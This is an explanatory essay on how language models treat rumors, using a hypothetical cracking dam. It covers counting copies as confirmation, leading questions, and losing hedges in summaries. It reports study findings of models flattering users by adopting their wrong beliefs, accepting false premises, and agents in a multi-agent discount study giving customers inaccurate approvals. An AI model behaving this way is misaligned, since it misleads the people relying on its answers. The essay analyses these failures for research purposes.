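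Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that a claim's wording affects these models more than its accuracy does. The gap between 46 and 9 percent doesn't establish this, because the discharge notes and Reddit posts contained different claims. One note advised patients with a bleeding esophagus to drink cold milk, and another warned against citrus before laboratory tests. Both sound like advice a doctor might give. The posts contained familiar myths, including one about the rectal use of garlic, and the models' training data may well have included text debunking them. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to put the same claims into both kinds of text.

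The study's tests of wording are better evidence, because the researchers presented the same claims neutrally and then with ten kinds of bad argument. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed them, or that ignoring them could have serious consequences. These two arguments mainly affected the results for discharge notes and made no material difference for the Reddit myths. An authority's endorsement may therefore increase acceptance most when a claim is already plausible.

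Most of the other arguments made models more skeptical. Adding that many people supported a claim reduced acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, possibly because the models had also been asked to look for fallacies and "many people believe it" is a textbook example. But agreement increases acceptance when a model sees the agreeing reports directly.

### When five reports count as one

Several reports that agree can be strong evidence, provided that they are independent. Suppose a rumor has a 10 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a supporting report is three times as likely to appear if the rumor is true as if it is false. Each independent report then triples the odds, so after n reports

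odds = (1/9) × 3ⁿ.

One report brings the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. Five reports bring them to 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

Now suppose that four of the five reports are copies of the first. Once the first report is online, other sites are about as likely to copy it whether the rumor is true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by about 1 and the probability stays near 25 percent. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be almost certain that the rumor is true, even though it is probably false.

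A copy can add evidence if the person copying it checks the story first. An editor who calls the fire department, and would have dropped the story if the department had denied it, has done some independent reporting. Many reports fall between a fresh investigation and a plain copy. For example, two reporters may interview different witnesses who have both read the same post.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what such partly dependent reports are worth. In their example, three reports from one source agree, and each has a 65 percent chance of being right. The table shows how the reports' value falls as their correlation (their tendency to be right or wrong together) rises. The last column applies these values to a claim that starts with a 50 percent probability.

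| Correlation | Three reports are worth | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 independent reports | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes about two thirds of what the second and third reports would have added. To estimate how strong the combined evidence from ten search results is, a model would need information about how the pages are related.

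### How models count copies

Copies are common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-duplicates. Their software linked 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because they sampled only about 28 percent of the archive, which left out many of the near-copies. In a labeled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same news agency story and 40 came from newspapers with a common owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

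Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation of its claim. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed each one to four models, either in one report or in three identical reports from different invented outlets. In some trials, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

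| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model makes a reasoning error when it accepts a claim more readily after seeing copies of a report. Accepting a claim is not necessarily an error in itself, because the prompts gave no way to know whether it was true. Llama and Phi-4 accepted claims much more readily after seeing copies, and the note had no significant effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64 to 76 percent, which could be chance, and it rejected or declined to judge every claim once it saw the note. But it accepted all 80 claims when the three reports used different wording, and still accepted 36 percent when a note identified those reports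 as rewrites of one story.

Naming famous sources didn't always make models more likely to accept a claim. When the three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News, Phi-4 accepted 55 percent of the claims instead of 90, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 50 percent instead of 76. Perhaps acceptance fell because it is odd for three rival organizations to publish the same words. When the reports under those names were worded differently from one another, Phi-4 accepted 95 percent of the claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 97 percent.

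Repetition can also overturn a model's usual ranking of sources. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, models normally favored a government agency over a social media account, but all 13 switched to the account's version when its table appeared twice. Naming two accounts above a single copy of the table had much less effect, and the models stayed with the government, so they were responding mainly to the repeated text. In Metales and colleagues' test, however, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. What makes copies persuasive seems to vary with the model and the task.

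One remedy is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tried this with false claims inserted into real news articles, keeping one report from each group of copies. Phi-4's acceptance of the copied claims fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. However, word-for-word matching recognized 92 percent of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 200 articles that an AI model had rewritten. A second method, which checks whether a report names any people, places or organizations that an earlier one did not, caught most of the rewrites but only 17 percent of the naturally occurring articles that drew on the same source.

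Training can also help. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on sets of reports that identified each report's source. The models learned to change their estimate when a report added a new observation, but not when it only repeated an earlier one. With ordinary training on the same material, eight retellings of one observation shifted the models' odds by a factor of about three, as much as a new independent report does in the 10 percent example. With the special training, the factor was about 1.1.

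The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues gave newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, this instruction and full details of how the reports were related. Both followed it almost perfectly. But when the reports were independent, the instruction raised their typical error to about 21 percentage points, while without it both had been almost exactly right. The best current models can evidently do this arithmetic when they know which reports depend on which. Search results seldom provide that information, and a model that treats every agreeing page as a copy will ignore real confirmation.

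### True posts, unsupported conclusions

A rumor can also arise when every source is accurate. One post may put a police officer at the scene as an attack began, and another may report that he died. Someone who reads both might conclude that he was the first victim, although neither post gives the order of the deaths. Shibutani described rumor as people piecing together an explanation from scattered news.

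Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether models make the same mistake. They used 1,090 rumors from six events discussed on Twitter, including the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings air crash. For each rumor, a model read a series of truthful posts that suggested the rumor was true without establishing it. The researchers built these feeds to mislead, so the results show how models respond to deliberate manipulation, not how often they err on an ordinary timeline.

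Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65 percent of the time. Proprietary models averaged 74.4 percent and open-weight models 70.3 percent. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported confidence of 0.8 or more in its reading of the posts and then accepted the rumor in at least half of all trials. For the Sydney café siege, one model mistook a count of 13 people for a count of hostages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased acceptance in the two small models tested this way. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

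Hu and colleagues tried two ways of catching the errors. They first ran each model five times and took a majority vote, which still accepted between 59.6 and 75 percent of the rumors. Voting corrects mistakes only when most runs are right. If each of five runs independently accepts a rumor 70 percent of the time, the majority will accept it about 84 percent of the time. The runs also weren't independent, since the same model read the same posts each time. The researchers then had another model judge the posts together with all five reports, and it accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 percent of the rumors. The judge was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might have done better.

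Checking for direct support worked better. For each post, a separate model checked whether the post, if accurate, would establish the claim or only make it plausible. If the posts promoted the claim but none established it, the model judging the claim received a warning. It could also answer "uncertain", which had not been an option before. On 158 rumors and 80 true claims, the share of correct decisions rose by 11.2 to 29 percentage points. In a version with fictional names and newly written posts, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

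Part of that gain may come from the extra option, because "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumor and wrong for every true claim. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 66 percent, since 158 of the 238 claims were rumors. With the check, the four models scored between 68 and 77 percent in the version with fictional names, and each scored lower with real names. The check also looks for a single decisive post, which it found in only 39 percent of the feeds about true claims. Some true conclusions follow from several posts together, as when altitude readings taken at different times show that a plane was falling fast. A model that required a single decisive post would treat those conclusions as uncertain too.

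## Does a worried or leading question change the answer?

A chat model is more likely to accept a false claim when the question presupposes it or the user says they believe it. Fearful wording seems to matter less, but researchers have tested it mainly on exam-style questions, not on rumors.

Real questions often mix these features, as a frightened user's "How long do I have before the dam bursts?" does. To separate them, take the rumor that Tarnley Dam is cracking and ask about it in three ways:

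- **Neutral:** "Is Tarnley Dam cracking?"
- **Presupposing:** "Why is Tarnley Dam cracking?"
- **Frightened:** "I'm terrified. Is Tarnley Dam cracking?"

The frightened version contains the same question as the neutral one, so only the fear could explain a different answer. A user can also press for agreement by adding "I'm sure it is" to any of the three.

### One wrong detail

Besides ordinary news questions, Suzgun and colleagues wrote some with false premises by changing one detail, such as who did something or when, in real BBC stories from four days. One article reported that the White House had begun or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation". The options were 53 percent, four other figures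 and "Insufficient information to answer".

The researchers put 100 such questions to each of four chatbots with web search. The chatbots scored between 19 and 70 percent on these altered questions, compared with 88 to 96 percent on ordinary ones. Random guessing would have scored about 17 percent. The table also shows how often each chatbot, in its reasoning, flagged or corrected the false premise.

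| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the invented detail in 64 percent of cases. Grok flagged fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude but chose the right option most often. It must have answered at least 11 of its 100 questions correctly without flagging the premise. Claude must have flagged the premise and still answered wrongly at least 32 times.

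This can happen because flagging a false premise requires a model to compare the question with what it has read, while answering correctly requires it to find the right report and stick to what the report supports. If a user asks why Tarnley Dam is cracking, one model might find the inspection report and explain that the brown water came from a drain, without mentioning that the question was mistaken. Another might warn the user that nobody has confirmed a crack, but then muddle the answer by explaining at length how old concrete fails.

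Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's result to its search, which often found the correct facts. But they also count abstaining as the right answer in this test, so Grok may just have been more likely to choose "Insufficient information". With only four chatbots, it is hard to tell how far the two skills diverge.

The questions were also written to mislead, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Chatbots did better in NPR's propaganda test, but that test used entirely invented events, many of which had fact checks online. A single swapped name in a true story is harder to catch because most search results will match the rest of the question.

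### From a question to a demand

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, come closest to comparing the neutral and presupposing versions of the dam question. For each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, they used five versions of a question, each presupposing the claim more strongly than the last. In the neutral version, they asked whether the claim was true. In the second, they presupposed it mildly: "It has come to my attention that…; can you tell me more?" In the third, they called the claim widely accepted and asked for further evidence. In the fourth, they requested an article confirming the claim, and in the fifth they demanded a report. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on.

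| Wording | Agreed with true claims | Rejected false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 80% | 84% |
| Mild presupposition | 84% | 79% |
| Strong presupposition | 86% | 76% |
| Request for an article | 89% | 70% |
| Demand for a report | 91% | 59% |

The more strongly the question presupposed a claim, the more often the model agreed with it, whether the claim was true or false. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 81 percent with the neutral question to 80 percent with the strong presupposition, because the gains on true claims nearly canceled the losses on false ones.

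Even so, the model's agreement is less informative after a demand for a report. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and count every false claim the model failed to reject as one it accepted. If the model agrees after a neutral question, the probability that the claim is true is 80/(80 + 16), or about 83 percent. After a demand for a report, it is 91/(91 + 41), or about 69 percent.

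The wording of the question had a larger effect on other models. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B, with medium reasoning, rejected 79 percent of false claims after neutral questions and 30 percent after demands. The results for demands overstate the problem, though, because someone who orders a report confirming a claim has asked for one-sided writing. "Why is Tarnley Dam cracking?" is closer to the two milder forms, which lowered Gemini's rejection rate for false claims by 5 to 8 points.

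Reasoning helped a little on false claims, but it also made models more likely to take a side. The researchers counted a neutral reply as correct for claims that were neither simply true nor simply false, but Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning gave one only 4 percent of the time. These claims differ from unresolved rumors, but a model that so rarely withholds judgment may also do badly when the facts are still unknown.

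### When the user states a belief

A user can pressure a model by stating an opinion, even if the question itself presupposes nothing. Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its user sycophancy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Chinese search engines. They asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each question with and without the sentence "I think the answer is Yes" (or "No"). The models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" without searching the web.

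A user's wrong belief lowered the share of correct answers by at most 5.2 percentage points, for Qwen with reasoning. That figure understates the effect, because Qwen's share of wrong answers rose by 12.1 points, from 29.3 to 41.4 percent. About 7 points of that rise came from replies that had been "Uncertain". Qwen adopted the user's mistake on 56.1 percent of the questions where it had first been uncertain, and Doubao with reasoning did so on 39.8 percent.

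These two models also answered "Uncertain" less often when the user was right. Doubao's share of "Uncertain" replies fell from 16 percent to 6 percent when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 5 percent when the user stated a correct one. DeepSeek without reasoning answered "Uncertain" slightly more often, so the pattern isn't universal. But "Uncertain" is the right answer for an unresolved rumor, and it seems to be the answer a confident user is most likely to change.

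*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models resisted wrong suggestions better on questions they usually got right. (It also cites a case in which GPT-4 abandoned answers after stating 98.9 percent confidence in them.) The results so far agree with the prediction, drawn from the basic law of rumor, that wording matters most where reliable information is scarce. But these experiments used questions with settled answers, so the prediction still needs to be tested on real rumors.

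Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of sycophancy is a misapplied form of a useful ability, updating on information in the prompt. Flattery may explain some of the rest, because makers train models partly on ratings from people, who like being agreed with. The researchers added suggested answers to multiple-choice questions and varied the supposed source. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed wrong suggestions from users more often than from an unidentified third party, but they followed apparently credible sources far more often than either. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

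The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the reply. The user's wrong belief still shifted the answers by about as much as before. A tendency to please the user doesn't easily explain this on its own. The result suggests that the models treat "I think it's cracking" as evidence about the dam and give it too much weight.

Users are sometimes right, so a model shouldn't simply ignore them. Shapira and colleagues also included questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and suggested the correct answer. Over both kinds of question, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21 percent. Opus looks worse when the suggestion comes from a reliable source, because it then adopted only 27 percent of suggestions, while Sonnet adopted 98 percent. A model that rarely accepts suggestions could miss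 real evidence, such as a report from someone who writes that they are standing on Tarnley Dam beside a widening crack, even though the model can't check it.

### Fear in the question

Direct tests of emotional wording mostly find small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions on mathematics, medicine, reading and everyday reasoning. One fearful sentence was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and they went in both directions. On school mathematics problems, fearful wording changed four models' scores by +0.1 to −1.3 percentage points. On medical questions, strengthening "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference.

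In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that insecure wording left GPT-4o mini's accuracy almost unchanged, at 92 percent. They tested only that model and ran no significance tests, so their result adds little evidence.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found larger effects, but their direction depended on the test. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions and gave them to two small open models, each in three versions. All six versions became more honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, but five of the six became less accurate on medical reasoning. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of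 answering. If larger models did the same, they might respond to the frightened question about the dam with reassurance and a crisis line number, but no information about the dam.

Models trained to sound friendly may react more strongly to emotion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness didn't significantly change the gap, and the researchers didn't test fear.

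Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth caused the drop in performance. When they trained small models on ordinary chat replies, without making them warmer, performance often fell by as much or more. They conclude that the mismatch between chat data and test questions caused most of the drop. But Ibrahim and colleagues had retrained three of their models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. The two checks used different models and quite different amounts of data, so they don't settle whether warmth was the cause.

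None of these experiments tested an unverified rumor, and most of the emotional sentences had nothing to do with whether the claim was true, whereas someone frightened about a dam is frightened by the rumor itself. The finding that anxious people pass on more rumors doesn't help here, because it is about people repeating rumors rather than asking about them. So far, there is good evidence that "Why is Tarnley Dam cracking?" tends to produce a worse answer than the neutral question if the rumor is false, but no comparable evidence about the effect of adding "I'm terrified."

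### Asking for a second look

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues told models not to go along with the user. This worked well for Qwen with reasoning, whose correct answers rose by 7.2 points after the user expressed a wrong belief. For Doubao without reasoning, wrong answers fell from 22 to 12 percent, but correct ones also fell, from 42 to 38, and "Uncertain" rose from 36 to 50. Unlike the earlier prompt, the new one also told the model to answer "Uncertain" when reliable information was lacking, so some of the extra caution may come from that instruction. This caution is a loss on settled questions but could be an improvement on a rumor that nobody has yet confirmed.

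Another remedy is to have the model check every premise before it answers. According to Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, methods that catch more false premises tend to do worse on ordinary questions, because they reject true premises too. Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false premise, and a checker catches 80 percent of those but also rejects just 10 percent of true premises. It will correctly challenge 40 questions and wrongly challenge 95. If Tarnley Dam really were cracking, wrongly rejecting that premise could be dangerous.

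Users can also ask the model to try again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" at a question by reviewing and summarizing the evidence and sources. He finds that the second answer is usually better and that asking for one is "almost always worth doing". His advice comes from long experience, and NPR's experiment did not test it.

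Caulfield's advice could plausibly work because a second search may find a page that the first one missed, but it can't help much while every available page repeats the rumor. The wording of the request probably matters too. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes studies in which models often adopted users' wrong suggestions when the users challenged their first answers. "Are you sure? Everyone here says it's cracking" favors one answer in a way that "Look at the evidence again" doesn't. A fair test of Caulfield's advice would use both true and false claims and compare his request with repeating the question, since a new answer might differ by chance.

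## What happens to doubt when a model retells a rumor?

When a chatbot rewords careful reports of a rumor, it often leaves out the doubt they expressed. People do the same when they retell rumors. Models also tone down overconfident claims, so a guess and a well-supported finding can end up sounding about equally certain.

### Leveling, sharpening and assimilation

Allport and Postman saw three changes in laboratory experiments where people passed on the description of a picture. The first was leveling, the loss of detail, with about 70 percent of the details disappearing within five or six retellings. The second was sharpening, in which the remaining details become more prominent, so that one odd feature may become the point of the story. The third was assimilation, in which people change the story to fit what they expect. One picture showed a Red Cross truck carrying explosives, but people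 retold it as carrying medical supplies. Another showed a white man holding a razor as he talked to a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the chains of retellings that used this picture, somebody said the Black man was holding the razor.

Later researchers objected that real rumors seldom pass along a single chain of people. Each person in the experiments heard the account once and couldn't ask questions, compare it with another version or go back to the source. In Schachter and Burdick's field experiment, the planted rumor spread through the girls' school with hardly any distortion, perhaps because it was short and the girls could discuss it.

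The picture experiments also didn't test what happens to doubt. The first person in each chain described a picture in plain view, so the account began as a confident report. A rumor often begins with "I think" or "somebody told me", and people can drop those words like any other detail when they retell it.

### How people lose track of certainty

Dubois, Rucker and Tormala (2011), in *From Rumors to Facts, and Facts to Rumors*, tested whether doubt survives retelling. They reasoned that people notice what they believe more than how sure they are of it, so they often pass on only the belief. According to IEDP's *From Rumour to Fact* (2011), in one of their four experiments a chain of people passed along a rumor that a restaurant put worm meat in its burgers. The first people in the chain learned that the source was very unsure of the rumor. That doubt was lost in the retelling, and people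 further along the chain were much less willing to eat there.

In another experiment, people passed on a recommendation for a hotel. The message stayed positive but lost its certainty, and recipients became less interested in booking a room. Retelling therefore removes information about how sure the source was, which makes a doubtful rumor more persuasive and a well-founded recommendation less so.

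Dubois and colleagues also found that people passed on their certainty or doubt better when the researchers drew attention to it. Rucker therefore advises people who want to stop a rumor to ask where it came from and whether the source was certain.

### Shields and milling

Doubt can be expressed in several ways, some more informative than others. *Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, 2016) classifies the doubt in Twitter posts about six rumors, three from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings and three from the 2014 Sydney café siege. In the paper's terms, a shield is wording that protects a post's author from having made a false statement. An attribution shield puts the responsibility on a source, while a plausibility shield marks the claim itself as uncertain. "Milling" refers to posts in which people worked on the rumor together by speculating, asking questions or challenging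 a source. The table applies the paper's main categories to the rumor about Tarnley Dam.

| Form of doubt | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribution shield, named source | "The fire chief said the dam is cracking" |
| Attribution shield, unnamed source | "Reports say the dam is cracking" |
| Attribution shield, implied source | "Apparently the dam is cracking" |
| Plausibility shield, personal | "I think the dam is cracking" |
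| Plausibility shield, impersonal | "The dam may be cracking" |
| Milling, leading question | "So is this why they closed the road?" |
| Milling, open question | "Is it true about the dam?" |
| Milling, comment on the uncertainty | "Nobody knows what's going on up there" |

The share of posts that expressed doubt ranged from 2 percent for one rumor to 43 percent for another. It could also change within minutes. After the Boston bombings, people wrongly speculated that a missing university student was one of the suspects. At first, 72 percent of the posts about him expressed doubt. Then someone falsely claimed that the police had named him over their radio, and only 13 percent of later posts expressed doubt.

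Repetition alone doesn't explain that drop in doubt, because people believed that new evidence had arrived. The kind of doubt also changed. "Might be" became less common, while the share of doubtful posts with words such as "apparently" and "reportedly" rose from 1.7 to 18 percent. These words suggest that somebody else has the evidence.

Twitter users could also repost a message unchanged, which preserved its hedges. Of 77 posts that affirmed a false rumor of police raids in Sydney while expressing some doubt, 70 were reposts of a single message from a news organization. A model that summarizes such a message may keep or drop its hedges.

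### One report, two summaries

Suppose that the first report about Tarnley Dam had been a careful one:

> An angler posted on Tuesday that Tarnley Dam might be cracking, because the water below it had turned brown. She said she had not seen a crack. The dam's operator said it would inspect the wall on Wednesday.

A summary can be much shorter and still keep who said it and how sure she was:

> An angler suspects that Tarnley Dam may be cracking after seeing brown water, but has not seen a crack. The operator will inspect the dam on Wednesday.

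Another summary of almost the same length loses both:

> Tarnley Dam is cracking, and the water below it has turned brown. The operator will send inspectors to examine the damage on Wednesday.

The second summary shows all three of Allport and Postman's changes. It drops the angler and her "might" (leveling), moves the crack to the front (sharpening), and turns the routine inspection into a response to damage (assimilation). The dam, the brown water, the operator and the day all remain, so a test that counted surviving facts would miss the most important change, the loss of doubt.

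A better test checks directly for changes in certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this purpose, such as whether a summary presents a tentative claim as definite and whether it still attributes claims to the right people. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) checks whether each version of a claim implies the original and whether the original implies that version. If the new version implies the original but the original doesn't imply the new version, the claim has become stronger. For example, "the dam is cracking" implies "the dam may be cracking", but not the reverse.

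### What model summaries leave out

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that most of the models it tested tended to make a text sound more certain when they reworded it. In one case, a small Qwen model paraphrased a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan as a definite finding. When models reworded a text repeatedly, most of the change came in the first version for scientific texts but built up over successive versions for medical texts.

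Models also drop the limits on a claim when they summarize it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Of the models tested, newer ones tended to do worse than older ones. The experiments on people suggest that a more specific instruction, such as "state how sure each source is", might help, but models may not respond as people do.

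Doubt expressed in conversational language may be especially likely to disappear when a text is shortened. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Shortening tended to reduce conversational hedges more than it increased formal ones, although the result varied with how the researchers prepared the text. Because rumors often circulate in casual language, a summary may remove the kind of hedge they most often contain.

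In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had AI agents handle a customer's request for a discount and tracked one hedge through the resulting documents. In the meeting transcript, a finance manager was personally inclined to support 18 percent, but the pricing committee had not approved it. The agents summarized the meeting, filled in a customer record and a sales forecast, and wrote to the customer. The researchers ran this process 150 times with ten models.

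The first summary left out the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 runs that could be scored. Only three first summaries misstated whether the committee had decided. Errors about the decision mostly appeared later, often when an agent had to choose one of four status labels for the customer record. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email wrongly stated that the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

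Errors of this kind arose in 96 runs, and later agents stopped 60 of them before they reached the customer. But when the customer record and the summary disagreed, the agent combining them chose the more definite version 41 times out of 50 and never pointed out the contradiction. The runs involved a discount rather than a rumor, and all of them used the same invented situation. Still, a chatbot faces a similar choice when it reads on one page that a dam "may be" cracking and on another that it is.

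Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations, and the software that writes those notes can leave out doubt too. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two such products on invented conversations in which someone mentioned that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. She later lost that status, but nobody in the conversations mentioned it. Both products stored her administrator status as fact, with no sign that it might be out of date. An agent relying on the notes then approved 11 or 12 of 16 requests, depending on the product, including all of those that only her old status would have justified. When the conversations included the change, both products updated their notes and the agent approved none of the requests.

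Kwon also varied how a note described Alice's status. With a flat statement that she was an administrator, all five models tested approved 81 percent of the requests. With "probably", they approved between none and 40 percent. Attributing the statement to "a user" made no difference for three of the models, and most models treated "reportedly" like a flat statement. These are small, constructed tests, but they suggest that the wording of a hedge matters. "Reportedly" was among the words that spread with the false accusation in Boston, and keeping it in a summary may not make the next model any more cautious.

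### A hundred retellings

Researchers have also adapted the telephone game to models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tracked how texts changed in tone, difficulty and length. In an experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed articles in different styles, and its answers to factual questions about them gradually got worse. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding languages or models to a chain of translations often increased the distortion.

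In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured certainty as well as content. They used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps and ran each chain 100 times. At each step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous version and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent.

The researchers tracked 26 details in one text, an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, about nine details survived, in a text that had shrunk to roughly 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Quotations and most percentages disappeared within a few steps, and half of the hedges were gone after the first.

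This is leveling, but it is weaker evidence that models restate doubtful claims as facts. The researchers tracked only two hedges, and one of them, "acknowledged concerns", hardly expresses doubt about a fact. The claims they tracked disappeared as quickly as the hedges. If a model drops "the budget is likely to increase" altogether, it hasn't made the prediction sound certain. To measure how often models make claims sound more certain, researchers would have to count the cases in which a claim survived without its hedge.

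In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. They scored the certainty of each from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). The scores began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all moved toward about 4.4. After 100 steps, the texts that began as confident averaged 4.54 and those that began as tentative averaged 4.29.

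The model made tentative texts more confident and confident texts more tentative, much as people did with the worm meat and the hotel. A score of 4.4 still leaves some doubt, so this result is milder than the loss of the manager's hedge. But readers could no longer tell from the wording which text had started as speculation.

How much a model distorts a story may depend on its instructions. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 21 roles, such as a sensationalist news agency, and had them rewrite stories repeatedly. Depending on the role and the subject, the distortion ranged from almost none to what the researchers classed as propaganda. Crime stories were distorted the most. So a chain of neutral summaries may be a poor guide to what happens when people ask models for exciting posts.

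In each experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed about 200 people either the original texts or the final versions. Readers of the original library story answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the final version. Only 1 percent of the second group could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan.

For the sweetener texts, however, people trusted the final versions more. On a seven-point scale, the credibility of the tentative text rose from 3.78 to 4.42, and people's willingness to share it rose from 3.19 to 4.20. Added confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the most assertive text also gained credibility, from 3.42 to 4.31, after the model had toned it down. Readers may simply have preferred the model's moderate style, whatever the evidence behind it. (Whether a hedged verdict on a rumor changes what people believe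 is a separate question.)

### A caution in the sixth paragraph

A model can also keep the doubt but put it where few readers will see it. In NPR's propaganda test, the researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals in 2025 had stayed in the country illegally. The reply first attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, then described "what's been reported". It noted in its sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", that Meta AI had found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation, and repeated this caution at the end.

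*Le Point* had never published the story. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding and was spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. In Starbird and colleagues' terms, the reply opened with a named attribution shield, but the attribution was false and made the claim look better supported than it would have with no source.

It would also have been more useful to check whether the article existed than to caution that governments hadn't confirmed the number of soldiers. A reader who reached the caution would still think that a well-known magazine had reported the number. Saying that confirmation had not appeared "yet" even suggested that it might be coming.

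University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse a reply if readers must scroll past repeated disinformation to find them. Moving the caution to the top would have helped, though it would not have corrected the false attribution. The order matters even more when someone shares only the opening paragraph, because the recipient sees the magazine's name but not the caution.

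### When a summary becomes a source

Suppose a chatbot turns the angler's post into "Tarnley Dam is cracking", and a user puts that answer on a blog. The next chatbot to search for the dam may find both the original post and the blog. The blog adds no evidence, but it leaves out the angler's doubt and any sign that the claim came from her post, so it can pass for independent confirmation. Software that removes only word-for-word copies would miss it because the wording has changed.

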